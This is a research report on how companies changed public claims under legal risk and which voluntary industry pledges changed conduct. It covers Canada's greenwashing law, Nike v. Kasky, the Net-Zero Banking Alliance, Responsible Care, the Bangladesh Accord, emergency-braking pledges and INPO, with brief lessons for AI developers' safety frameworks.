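In June 2024 Canada began to require companies to prove the environmental claims they use to promote themselves. Many large Canadian companies had published climate targets years earlier, so we can compare what they wrote before and after the change. We can make similar comparisons for Nike's statements about its factories, a climate alliance of banks, US companies' diversity pledges and websites' privacy notices.

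### Canada's rules on environmental claims

The new rules were part of Bill C-59, which became law on 20 June 2024. The Competition Bureau's guidance, *Environmental claims and the Competition Act* (2025), explains the two main provisions. A company must properly test a product's environmental benefits before advertising them. To claim environmental benefits for its whole business, a company needed "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology".

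The rules also shifted the burden of proof to companies. Under Canada's older ban on misleading advertising, the Bureau has to prove that a claim is false or misleading. Under the new provisions, it only has to prove that the company made an environmental claim to the public to promote something, and the company must then produce its evidence. In one of the Bureau's examples, a business advertises that it is on its way to net-zero emissions by 2050 but has no concrete plan. The business would probably break the law even if it had good intentions.

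According to *Bill C-59* (Sood, 2025), a company could pay up to C$10 million for a first violation, or three times what it gained from the claim. If nobody can calculate the gain, the limit is 3% of its worldwide revenue. From June 2025, private groups could also bring cases with permission from the Competition Tribunal, which hears these disputes.

Parliament did not define "internationally recognized methodology", so companies had to guess what it meant for almost a year, until the Bureau published its final guidance. In that guidance, the Bureau said it would probably accept a method recognised in at least two countries.

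#### The Pathways Alliance

The Pathways Alliance represented Canada's six largest oil sands companies, which had jointly promised to reach net-zero emissions from production by 2050. According to CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules*, the group had spent millions of dollars on a national campaign about its climate work. In June 2024 it removed everything from its website except a short notice. In the notice, Pathways Alliance (2024) called the removal "a direct consequence of the new legislation" and said it still believed its statements were accurate.

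The website returned within a month with much vaguer wording. The Pembina Institute, which campaigns for clean energy, compares the two versions in *Greenwashing legislation has resulted in less talk from Pathways*. On the old site, Pathways promised to cut emissions by 22 million tonnes a year by 2030. On the new one, it said it was "pursuing emissions efficiencies", which could mean less carbon per barrel even if total emissions rose. Its member companies also deleted their sustainability reports.

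The companies may have removed claims that they could not support, as the law intended, or they may have removed true claims because proving them was expensive and risky. The deleted reports fit the second explanation better. According to the Pembina Institute, they already cited recognised standards, and the companies had used some of them in regulatory filings.

The 2030 target fits the first explanation better. About half of the planned cuts depended on a network to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. *Canada's oil producers target late 2027 for Pathways carbon capture decision* (Stephenson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the project had shrunk to 6 million tonnes by the mid-2030s, with another 10 million by 2045. Kendall Dilling, who heads the group, now called the Oil Sands Alliance, said the earlier scale and timeline would have been "very difficult to manage".

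The law on environmental claims probably did not cause the delay. The Pathways companies had proposed the project in 2021 and had not committed to building it when the law passed three years later. Cost is a more likely reason. The chief executive of Cenovus, a member company, put it at up to C$30 billion. The same bill, C-59, also contained a tax credit for carbon capture that the companies had lobbied for. Shell decided to build its own project less than a week after the bill passed, while the Pathways companies made no decision.

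In July 2026 the companies signed an agreement with the federal and Alberta governments that includes further financial support. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Trilateral Pathways MOU*, the agreement also links the project to a new oil pipeline, and the first infrastructure is due to operate by 2032. The companies do not expect to make a final investment decision before late 2027.

#### Did other companies go silent?

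Few did so completely. Sood found that by September 2024, at least 34 companies in the S&P/TSX Composite Index, Canada's main share index, had added disclaimers or removed environmental disclosures because of the law. They made up 15% of the index, and most were energy companies.

Two later studies of the same index reached different conclusions about whether reporting had declined. *Perception vs. Reality* (2025), by the consultancy Millani, covers 211 companies, and *Climate disclosure at a crossroads* (2025), by the law firm Torys, covers 217.

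| Study | What it measured | Previous year | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millani | Companies with a sustainability report | 73% | 76% |
| Torys | Companies with a sustainability, climate or similar report | 95% | 91% |
| Torys | Companies with a net-zero target | 45% | 39% |
| Torys | Companies disclosing emissions from their operations and purchased energy | About the same | 86% |

The studies probably disagree because they define a report differently. Millani counted only reports published in 2025 or covering 2024, while Torys also counted documents such as climate action plans. Both samples also change slightly each year as companies join and leave the index.

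Millani found 11 companies, all in mining, oil and similar industries, that published no report and gave Bill C-59 as the reason. Seven of them had published one within the previous two years. If those seven had continued, the reporting rate would have been 79% instead of 76%.

*More companies are reporting emissions even as actual reductions lag* (Bickis, 2025) describes another study of the index, which found that the share of companies reporting their own emissions rose from 72% for 2021 to 79% for 2023. Weighted by market value, however, the share fell from 91% to 88%, because several large energy producers had removed their disclosures after the law passed. Counting companies equally therefore understates how much information disappeared.

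The effect on climate targets is less clear. Millani found that among companies with targets, 16% weakened them, 12% strengthened them and 72% left them unchanged. It also cites a Harvard Business Review study of 75 of the world's largest companies, in which 13% scaled back their climate strategies. The 16% and 13% figures measure different things, but they suggest that some Canadian companies would have scaled back even without the law. In the Torys study, 24% of companies mentioned Bill C-59 or the related amendments, while 38% wrote that political or regulatory changes more generally had influenced their strategy, targets or disclosure.

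Millani also noticed a more cautious tone and fewer forward-looking details, such as emissions targets, though it did not measure the reports' quality. Royal Bank of Canada, for example, dropped its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance by 2025 and blamed uncertainty about how to measure it and the possible penalties. Sood leaves open whether the bank's concern was justified. The bank helps fund the institute that published Sood's paper.

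None of these studies measured whether companies did less to cut emissions because of the law. Lisa DeMarco, a climate lawyer quoted in National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, did not think companies had abandoned their climate policies. If she is right, the public mainly lost information about those policies.

#### How companies' silence helped to change the law

Companies also used their silence as an argument against the rules. When the Bureau consulted the public in 2024, 173 of the 204 responses that Sood analysed warned of unintended consequences, particularly that companies would disclose and invest less. *Canada's greenwashing amendment* (Savage and Exner-Pirot, 2025) called for repeal because of the law's "dramatic silencing effect". A scholar of greenwashing disputed this in Corporate Knights, arguing that companies could have offered evidence for their claims instead.

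The government largely accepted the companies' argument. In its November 2025 budget, it said the rules had made investment less certain and had sometimes set back environmental work, according to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Budget 2025*. In March 2026 Parliament removed the requirement to use an internationally recognised method and stopped private groups from bringing cases about the environmental benefits of a business.

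Much of the law remains. Kuzma and Rudge (2026) explain in *Further amendments to the environmental claims provisions of the Competition Act* that companies still need adequate evidence, and private groups can still seek permission to challenge claims about products. They also note that nobody had yet filed a case with the Tribunal over an environmental claim under the Act's deceptive marketing rules. Companies had deleted reports and Parliament had loosened the law before anyone found out how the Tribunal would apply it.

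### Nike v. Kasky

Nike's public statements gained legal weight through a court ruling instead of a new statute. In 1996 and 1997, journalists and campaigners alleged that factories making Nike's products underpaid workers and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It said, for instance, that workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage and that factories followed local safety laws. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike, alleging that these statements were false and misleading.

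Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered Nike's statements part of a public debate, which the First Amendment strongly protects. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers to sell products. Under this ruling, a company could still argue about globalisation, but if it made factual claims about its factories to promote sales, it "must speak truthfully". The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false.

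The ruling created a broad risk because, at the time, anyone in California could sue on behalf of the public without showing that a customer had relied on a statement or lost money. Kasky wanted Nike to give up money it had made through the alleged deception and to pay for a court-approved campaign correcting its claims.

#### Nike's silence and its return to reporting

Later in 2002 Nike asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The same day, it announced that it would not publish its annual corporate responsibility report, according to a company statement reprinted in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Nike will not publish its annual CSR report*. It had also turned down interviews and invitations to speak. One of its lawyers, Laurence Tribe, argued that speaking would become "far more risky than simply keeping silent".

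Nike had reason to worry because a report on its factories would have contained many statements that Kasky or others could challenge. But withholding the report also gave its lawyers an example of the harm they were describing to the Supreme Court. We cannot tell how much each consideration mattered to Nike, and the Pathways Alliance's motives are similarly unclear.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the issue, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Nike, Inc. v. Kasky* (2002). Nike and Kasky settled that September. In their joint announcement, published by Nike (2003), the company agreed to spend an additional $1.5 million on workplace programmes through the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring body to which it already belonged. This was about 0.15% of the nearly $1 billion Nike spent on advertising and marketing in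 1997. The settlement left the California ruling in place.

Nike resumed reporting in April 2005 with a report that was more candid than its statements in the 1990s. It published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories and acknowledged problems such as excessive hours and restricted access to toilets. One possible reason is that admitting violations carries less legal risk than assuring customers that there are none.

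In November 2004, before Nike resumed reporting, California voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private lawsuits under the state's unfair competition law to people who had lost money or property. The ruling still applied, but far fewer people could use it to sue. Years of pressure from campaigners and universities may have influenced Nike's decision to resume reporting as much as either legal change.

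It is harder to say whether the lawsuit improved conditions in the factories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*, Kasky dropped the case because he was satisfied that conditions had improved and that Nike had accepted outside scrutiny. His lawyer credited the suit with drawing Nike's attention to the problems. But *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examined audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results. It did not test the effect of the lawsuit.

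### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In Canada and in Nike's case, companies faced legal risk for making claims they could not support. Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance instead risked breaking the law by jointly keeping their pledge. Forty-three banks founded the alliance with UN support in April 2021. Members promised to bring emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030.

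In October 2022, 19 US state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Republicans in Congress later investigated whether climate alliances were cartels. Competing banks can break antitrust law if they agree not to lend to an industry, but members of the alliance set their own targets and decided individually whom to lend to. No court found that the alliance had broken the law.

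All six banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, and Canada's largest banks soon followed. In April 2025 the remaining members relaxed the requirement to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC and Barclays left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

The timing suggests politics mattered at least as much as antitrust law. The big American banks stayed for two years after the states demanded their documents, then left within weeks of Donald Trump's election. But legal pressure was also growing. Texas and other states sued three large asset managers over their climate policies on 27 November 2024, nine days before Goldman Sachs became the first of the six banks to leave.

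Most of the American banks that left said they would keep pursuing their own climate goals, although in February 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its targets for the emissions it finances.

The pledges may also have had little effect on lending in the first place. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used lending records from 19 European countries to compare banks with and without climate commitments. Both groups lent less to the high-emission industries that the committed banks had targeted, but the committed banks' cuts were not measurably larger. The results rule out an additional cut of more than 2.6%. If American banks behaved similarly, the alliance's collapse removed a public promise but changed lending very little.

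### Diversity pledges in US annual reports

Many American companies expanded their diversity pledges after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Three later changes made those pledges legally riskier:

- In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The decision did not cover employers, but it encouraged lawsuits against them.
- In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rule requiring listed companies to disclose the diversity of their boards and explain a lack of it.
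- In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make contractors certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes. A false certification can lead to triple damages.

Goldberg, Krolik and Boyce (2025), in the New York Times, analysed the annual filings of S&P 500 companies and found that the number using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" had fallen by nearly 60% from 2024. Almost four in five companies still described some kind of diversity initiative, which means many had stopped using the phrase but continued to write about diversity.

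Besides legal risk, companies may also have been responding to activist boycotts and the new administration's open hostility to these programmes. Canada offers a rough comparison because it made no similar legal change. Millani found that 99% of Canadian companies with a sustainability report still covered diversity in their 2025 reports, but the share with targets for managers fell from 46% to 38%. More of them also used terms such as "belonging". This suggests that companies would have changed some of their language without new laws at home, although American law may have influenced the Canadian companies that do business in the United States.

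Some companies also changed their conduct. Target announced in January 2025 that it would end its goals for hiring and promoting minority employees. But counts of words in annual reports don't measure how many people companies hired or promoted. In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) found large gaps between what American companies said about diversity and whom they employed. A company that deletes such language may therefore have been doing little about diversity anyway, while another may continue a successful programme under a different name.

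### Privacy notices under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did the most to increase disclosure. Since May 2018 it has required organisations to explain what personal data they collect, why they need it, who receives it and how long they keep it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A website that removes its privacy notice can still be fined, because failing to inform users is a violation. Earlier EU law required some of this information, so European notices were partly mandatory before 2018.

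*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz et al., 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU as the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The share with a privacy policy rose by about five percentage points to 84.5%, and 72.6% of sites that already had one updated it around the deadline. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 by late May. Some of the earlier growth may have come from websites preparing for the law, which the EU adopted in 2016, but policies had been getting longer for many years. The 18% jump in the last two months is better evidence that the law had an effect.

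Longer privacy policies can still be vague. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal et al., 2020) compared 6,278 English-language policies with their earlier versions, using software to assess what each one covered. The new versions covered more uses of data and were more specific on average, but many still did not meet key GDPR requirements, and some covered more subjects less specifically.

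Websites also changed their behavior, at least briefly. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of tools such as advertising and visitor measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely. Websites may have cut back because they expected strict enforcement, then added suppliers again when it did not come.

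### Which response was most common?

| Case | What created the legal risk | Change in words | Evidence about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian climate claims | Making claims without enough evidence | Silence from some energy companies, more caution elsewhere | The Pathways project shrank, probably because of cost |
| Nike | Making misleading claims about factories | Silence, then fuller disclosure | Monitoring brought limited improvement |
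| Banking alliance | Possibly keeping a joint pledge | Withdrawal from the alliance | In Europe, pledges had made no measurable difference to lending |
| US diversity pledges | Running programmes that might be illegal | New labels and vaguer wording | Some companies ended programmes, but the effect on hiring is unclear |
| EU privacy notices | Failing to give required information | Longer, fuller notices, some of them vaguer | Websites used fewer suppliers, mostly for a short time |

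Where companies could choose what to say, they most often responded with more cautious wording. Complete silence was less common, and in Canada it came mainly from large energy companies, whose claims attracted the most scrutiny. Lyon and Maxwell's model does not fit this well, since it predicts silence mainly from companies with good reputations. Disclosure increased most reliably under the GDPR, which specified what organisations had to disclose and penalised silence. Lasting improvements in conduct were the rarest response, although few of the studies measured conduct.

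California's SB 53 combines features of the GDPR and Canada's rules. Like the GDPR, it requires large AI developers to publish information on a list of subjects, so they cannot legally remove their frameworks the way the Pathways Alliance removed its website. But SB 53 lets them decide how much to promise on each subject, so these cases suggest it will produce longer frameworks with more cautious promises.

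## Which kinds of pledge changed conduct in other industries?

A company can keep a pledge without changing what it does, so the most useful evidence comes from pledges whose results researchers have measured. Carmakers' promise to fit automatic emergency brakes has the clearest record of success. The chemical industry's promise to reduce pollution produced no measurable benefit, even after outside auditors began checking it. Pledges by clothing brands, food and drink companies and nuclear plant operators help explain the difference, although companies often choose pledges that suit them.

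### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Companies promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each decided how much to reduce and how.

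Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by 2000.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants.

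1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given part of the industry, would normally emit that year.
3. They measured how far each plant was above or below that figure, and averaged the results for each company.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

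Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The cautious conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make members improve faster, though the results don't establish that it made them worse.

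The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so members could truthfully say they were polluting less. But non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, but it does not compare them with non-members.

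Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. Because companies that join may differ from those that don't, they based this estimate on regulators' pressure on companies over pollution, which they assumed affects accidents only by influencing whether a company joins. If that pressure also made plants safer in other ways, the estimate is too high. Their other method, comparing members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

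A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents, since an explosion can destroy its plant. Most of the harm from pollution, however, falls on other people. This could explain why shared advice on safety worked better than a general promise to pollute less.

The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its own regulatory body. Members could gain from this even if they did not reduce pollution any faster.

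#### Did outside certification help?

From 2005 the association required members to hire independent auditors, who visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Companies had to renew their certification every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' plants and other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible effect in data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

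The most likely explanation is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but the programme still did not require any particular level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork and procedures were in order. By 2002, government regulation also required much of what the original programme had asked for, so certification may have had less to add.

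Illinois's audits of AI companies' safety frameworks could have the same weakness.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands responded with two safety programmes. More than 200 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with the global unions IndustriALL and UNI. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

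The Accord and the Alliance both sent engineers to inspect factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and required the factories to make repairs. They differed mainly in who could act against a brand that didn't meet its obligations. Under the Accord, unions could take a dispute to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, and then to binding arbitration, with a decision that a national court could enforce. Unions were not parties to the Alliance and had no such right under it.

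#### What did arbitration achieve?

The unions used the clause against two brands, in cases administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time and had not ensured that factories could afford the work. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

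IndustriALL reported that one of the brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which is useful but probably not enough for major structural work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal closed both cases that July, after the brands had met all the settlement terms.

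The unions obtained money for repairs, but the settlements kept the brands' names secret. Customers could not tell which companies had been accused of neglecting their suppliers, so the brands avoided much of the damage to their reputations.

#### Did the binding programme repair more?

Repair rates do not show a clear advantage for the Accord. By late 2018, each programme reported that factories had completed roughly nine in ten of the repairs its inspectors had called for. Neither had finished when its original five-year term ended.

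The comparison is rough because each group counted its own repairs, and the Accord covered more than twice as many factories. Some factories supplied members of both groups, so both could take credit for the same work. The Alliance may also have done more than it would have without the Accord, because its members faced constant comparison with a stricter programme.

The programmes also shared a strong penalty. If a factory refused to make repairs, the brands in its programme would stop buying from it, and it could lose most of its customers. This threat may have mattered more to factory owners than whether a union could take a brand to arbitration. The arbitration clause instead dealt with brands that demanded repairs without helping to pay for them.

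### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on virtually all their new cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

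IIHS (2016) set out the pledge in precise terms. The deadline was 1 September 2022 for vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded, and 2025 for heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the brakes had to reduce a car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A company met the first deadline if at least 95% of the relevant vehicles it built in the following year had the system, and it could exclude manual-transmission vehicles from that count.

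The pledge carried no fine, but the organisers published each company's progress every year.

| Production year ending in August | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About half of all vehicles had the system |
| 2020 | Ten companies had reached 95%, but five were below 50% |
| 2022 | 15 companies had reached 95% |
| 2023 | All 20 had reached 95% |

NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* gives the figures for 2018, and IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) gives those for 2020. The companies supplied the numbers themselves and attested that their systems met the standard.

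#### Did the pledge make a difference?

Many carmakers would have fitted the brakes anyway, because the technology was already spreading and both NHTSA and IIHS rewarded it in their safety ratings. The best evidence that the pledge mattered is how quickly the slowest companies caught up as the deadline approached. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis raised the share of its vehicles fitted with the system from 43% in 2021 to 96% a year later. General Motors went from 73% to 98% between 2022 and 2023, and Porsche from 70% to 96%, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

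When NHTSA encouraged two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear-view systems, through its ratings alone, only about 70% of vehicles had them. With both ratings and a pledge, about 90% of new vehicles had automatic braking in 2022, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The technologies differ in cost and appeal, so the pledge may not account for the whole difference.

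Some companies also did less where the pledge let them. Companies did not have to count heavier pickups and vans until later, and in 2023 General Motors had fitted the system to 6% of its own. Ford had fitted it to 78%, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan to all of theirs.

#### How did carmakers react to a stricter rule?

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking, and the agency issued a much stricter standard than the pledge in 2024. The agency said the vast majority of crashes causing death, injury or property damage happen above 25 mph, the top speed in the pledge's tests. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year.

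The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to have the rule repealed. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it noted that the industry had already met its voluntary pledge and denied that it opposed the technology. Its president called the new standard "practically impossible with available technology" and said only one vehicle NHTSA tested had met the stopping requirements. The association preferred the European standard, which allows a system to make some crashes less severe without avoiding them.

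*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. The agency said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light.

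The Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The carmakers' objection, however, was to how well the brakes must work. The test results suggest this objection was partly genuine, although companies also had less reason to solve the problem quickly while they were trying to get the rule repealed.

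When the carmakers made their pledge, NHTSA estimated that it would bring the brakes to new cars three years sooner than regulation could. The gain now looks larger, since companies met the pledge six years before the rule's original deadline. But the carmakers had promised performance that was already achievable, and they resisted when the government asked for performance that was not yet common.

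### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations made pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, argued that it would achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* records. NHTSA made a similar argument for the braking pledge, but the Responsibility Deal gave companies much more freedom.

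Every partner accepted five core commitments, such as to "encourage and enable people to adopt a healthier diet", which set no target or deadline. Partners then chose more specific pledges from a list that industry had helped write. According to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, 16 of the 21 members of the main governing group represented industry. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats on the alcohol group, including the chair.

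The same evaluation found that partners preferred to give consumers information rather than change what they sold or how they marketed it. Most of their pledges were therefore likely to have little effect on health, even though they could have chosen stronger voluntary measures, such as limits on their own advertising.

Partners could also join the programme without accepting its harder parts. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that the programme had 776 partners by June 2015, but only 78 had signed the 2012 pledge to reduce salt, and several large companies were missing. Each of the salt pledges for caterers had between 9 and 15 signatories.

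#### How much would companies have done anyway?

*Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) examined organisations' plans and progress reports for signs that the exercise pledges had led them to do anything they would not have done anyway. A company could, for example, promise to continue a cycling scheme it already ran and then report success.

Evaluators who applied this approach across the programme concluded that much of the pledged activity was already under way when companies signed, or would probably have happened anyway. The exact share is uncertain because they had to rely mainly on partners' own reports, some of which were too vague to classify. Still, the evaluations offer little support for Lansley's prediction of faster progress.

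A pledge with a precise target doesn't necessarily change conduct. In May 2010 a group of large American food manufacturers formally agreed to sell one trillion fewer calories a year by 2012 than in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. Any fall in sales between 2007 and the agreement therefore counted towards the target. The eventual reduction was several times the target, which may mean that the target was too easy or that sales were already falling.

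### INPO and the nuclear industry

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, review how it is run and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value.

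INPO also has two sources of pressure that Responsible Care lacked. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers its grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown.

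The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept that view but note that INPO had advantages besides the threat of punishment. Few companies ran nuclear plants, and regulation limited competition between them, so they lost little by helping a rival improve. AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely.

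INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every US operator belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its detailed plant evaluations confidential. This may encourage staff to be frank with reviewers, but it leaves the public to judge the system mainly by the industry's overall safety record.

### Which features deserve the credit?

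| Pledge | Precision | Outside checking | Penalty | Cost of leaving | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Many procedures, no emissions targets | None required | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Loss of trade association membership | No faster cuts in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Much the same | Auditors certify management systems | Loss of certification or membership | Loss of trade association membership | No detectable improvement from certification |
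| Bangladesh Accord | Specific repairs with deadlines | Engineers inspect factories | Binding arbitration for brands, lost customers for factories | High during the contract | About nine in ten repairs complete by late 2018 |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Specific repairs with deadlines | Engineers inspect factories | Lost customers for factories, no union arbitration | Mainly reputation | About nine in ten repairs complete by late 2018 |
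| Emergency braking | 95% of vehicles by a set date | Organisers publish companies' own figures | Bad publicity | Mainly reputation | All 20 companies complied, and the slowest probably sped up |
| Responsibility Deal | Mostly vague | Partners report on themselves | None | Very low | Probably little |
| INPO | Detailed operating standards | Industry teams review each plant | Higher premiums, action by the regulator | Loss of insurance | Safety improved, but INPO's share is unknown |

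Companies chose to join most of these programmes, so a programme's record may partly reflect which companies signed up. This probably made the Responsibility Deal's pledges look more effective than they were, because companies could pledge to do things they were already doing. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Such companies usually improve faster because they have more easy cuts left to make, so their presence does not readily explain why members improved more slowly than non-members. However, members may only have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more thoroughly.

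Nearly every carmaker joined the braking pledge, so its success cannot be due to a few unusually careful companies signing up. But this also leaves no group of non-signatories for comparison. The evidence for crediting the pledge is the late rush to meet it by companies such as Stellantis and General Motors.

Precision helped change conduct to some extent when a company pledged a result it would not otherwise have reached by the deadline. Carmakers had to fit a particular device to a particular share of their vehicles, and anyone could see who was behind. Responsible Care was also detailed, but it specified procedures, and a company could follow them all without cutting its emissions by any particular amount.

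The evidence on outside checking is unusually good because the chemical association imposed certification on all its members at once instead of letting companies volunteer. Researchers could therefore compare the same plants before and after certification, and they found no benefit. Yet carmakers' own figures, which nobody audited in the same way, accompanied a large change. Publishing the right measurement seems to matter more than having an outsider certify the process behind it. Self-reported figures worked for carmakers partly because a false claim about a car's brakes would be easy to expose, whereas a false claim about how well a company protects its model weights would not be.

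It is harder to show that **penalties** changed conduct. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO fits that description, but so many other things favoured it that nobody can isolate the effect of its penalties. Arbitration under the Accord produced money that the unions would probably not have obtained otherwise, but the Accord's overall repair rate was no higher than the Alliance's. The carmakers kept their pledge without any formal penalty, but it was fairly cheap to keep and gave them a feature to advertise.

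The evidence is weakest for the **difficulty of leaving**. Leaving was hardest for INPO's members and the Accord's brands, but both programmes also had frequent inspections and serious penalties. None of the studies compares companies that could easily leave a pledge with similar ones that could not, so the separate effect of this difficulty is unmeasured. Brands signed the Accord within weeks of a disaster, when refusing would have been embarrassing, and the contract bound them for five years, even after public attention had faded. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general similarly preserve promises it made when it needed their consent.
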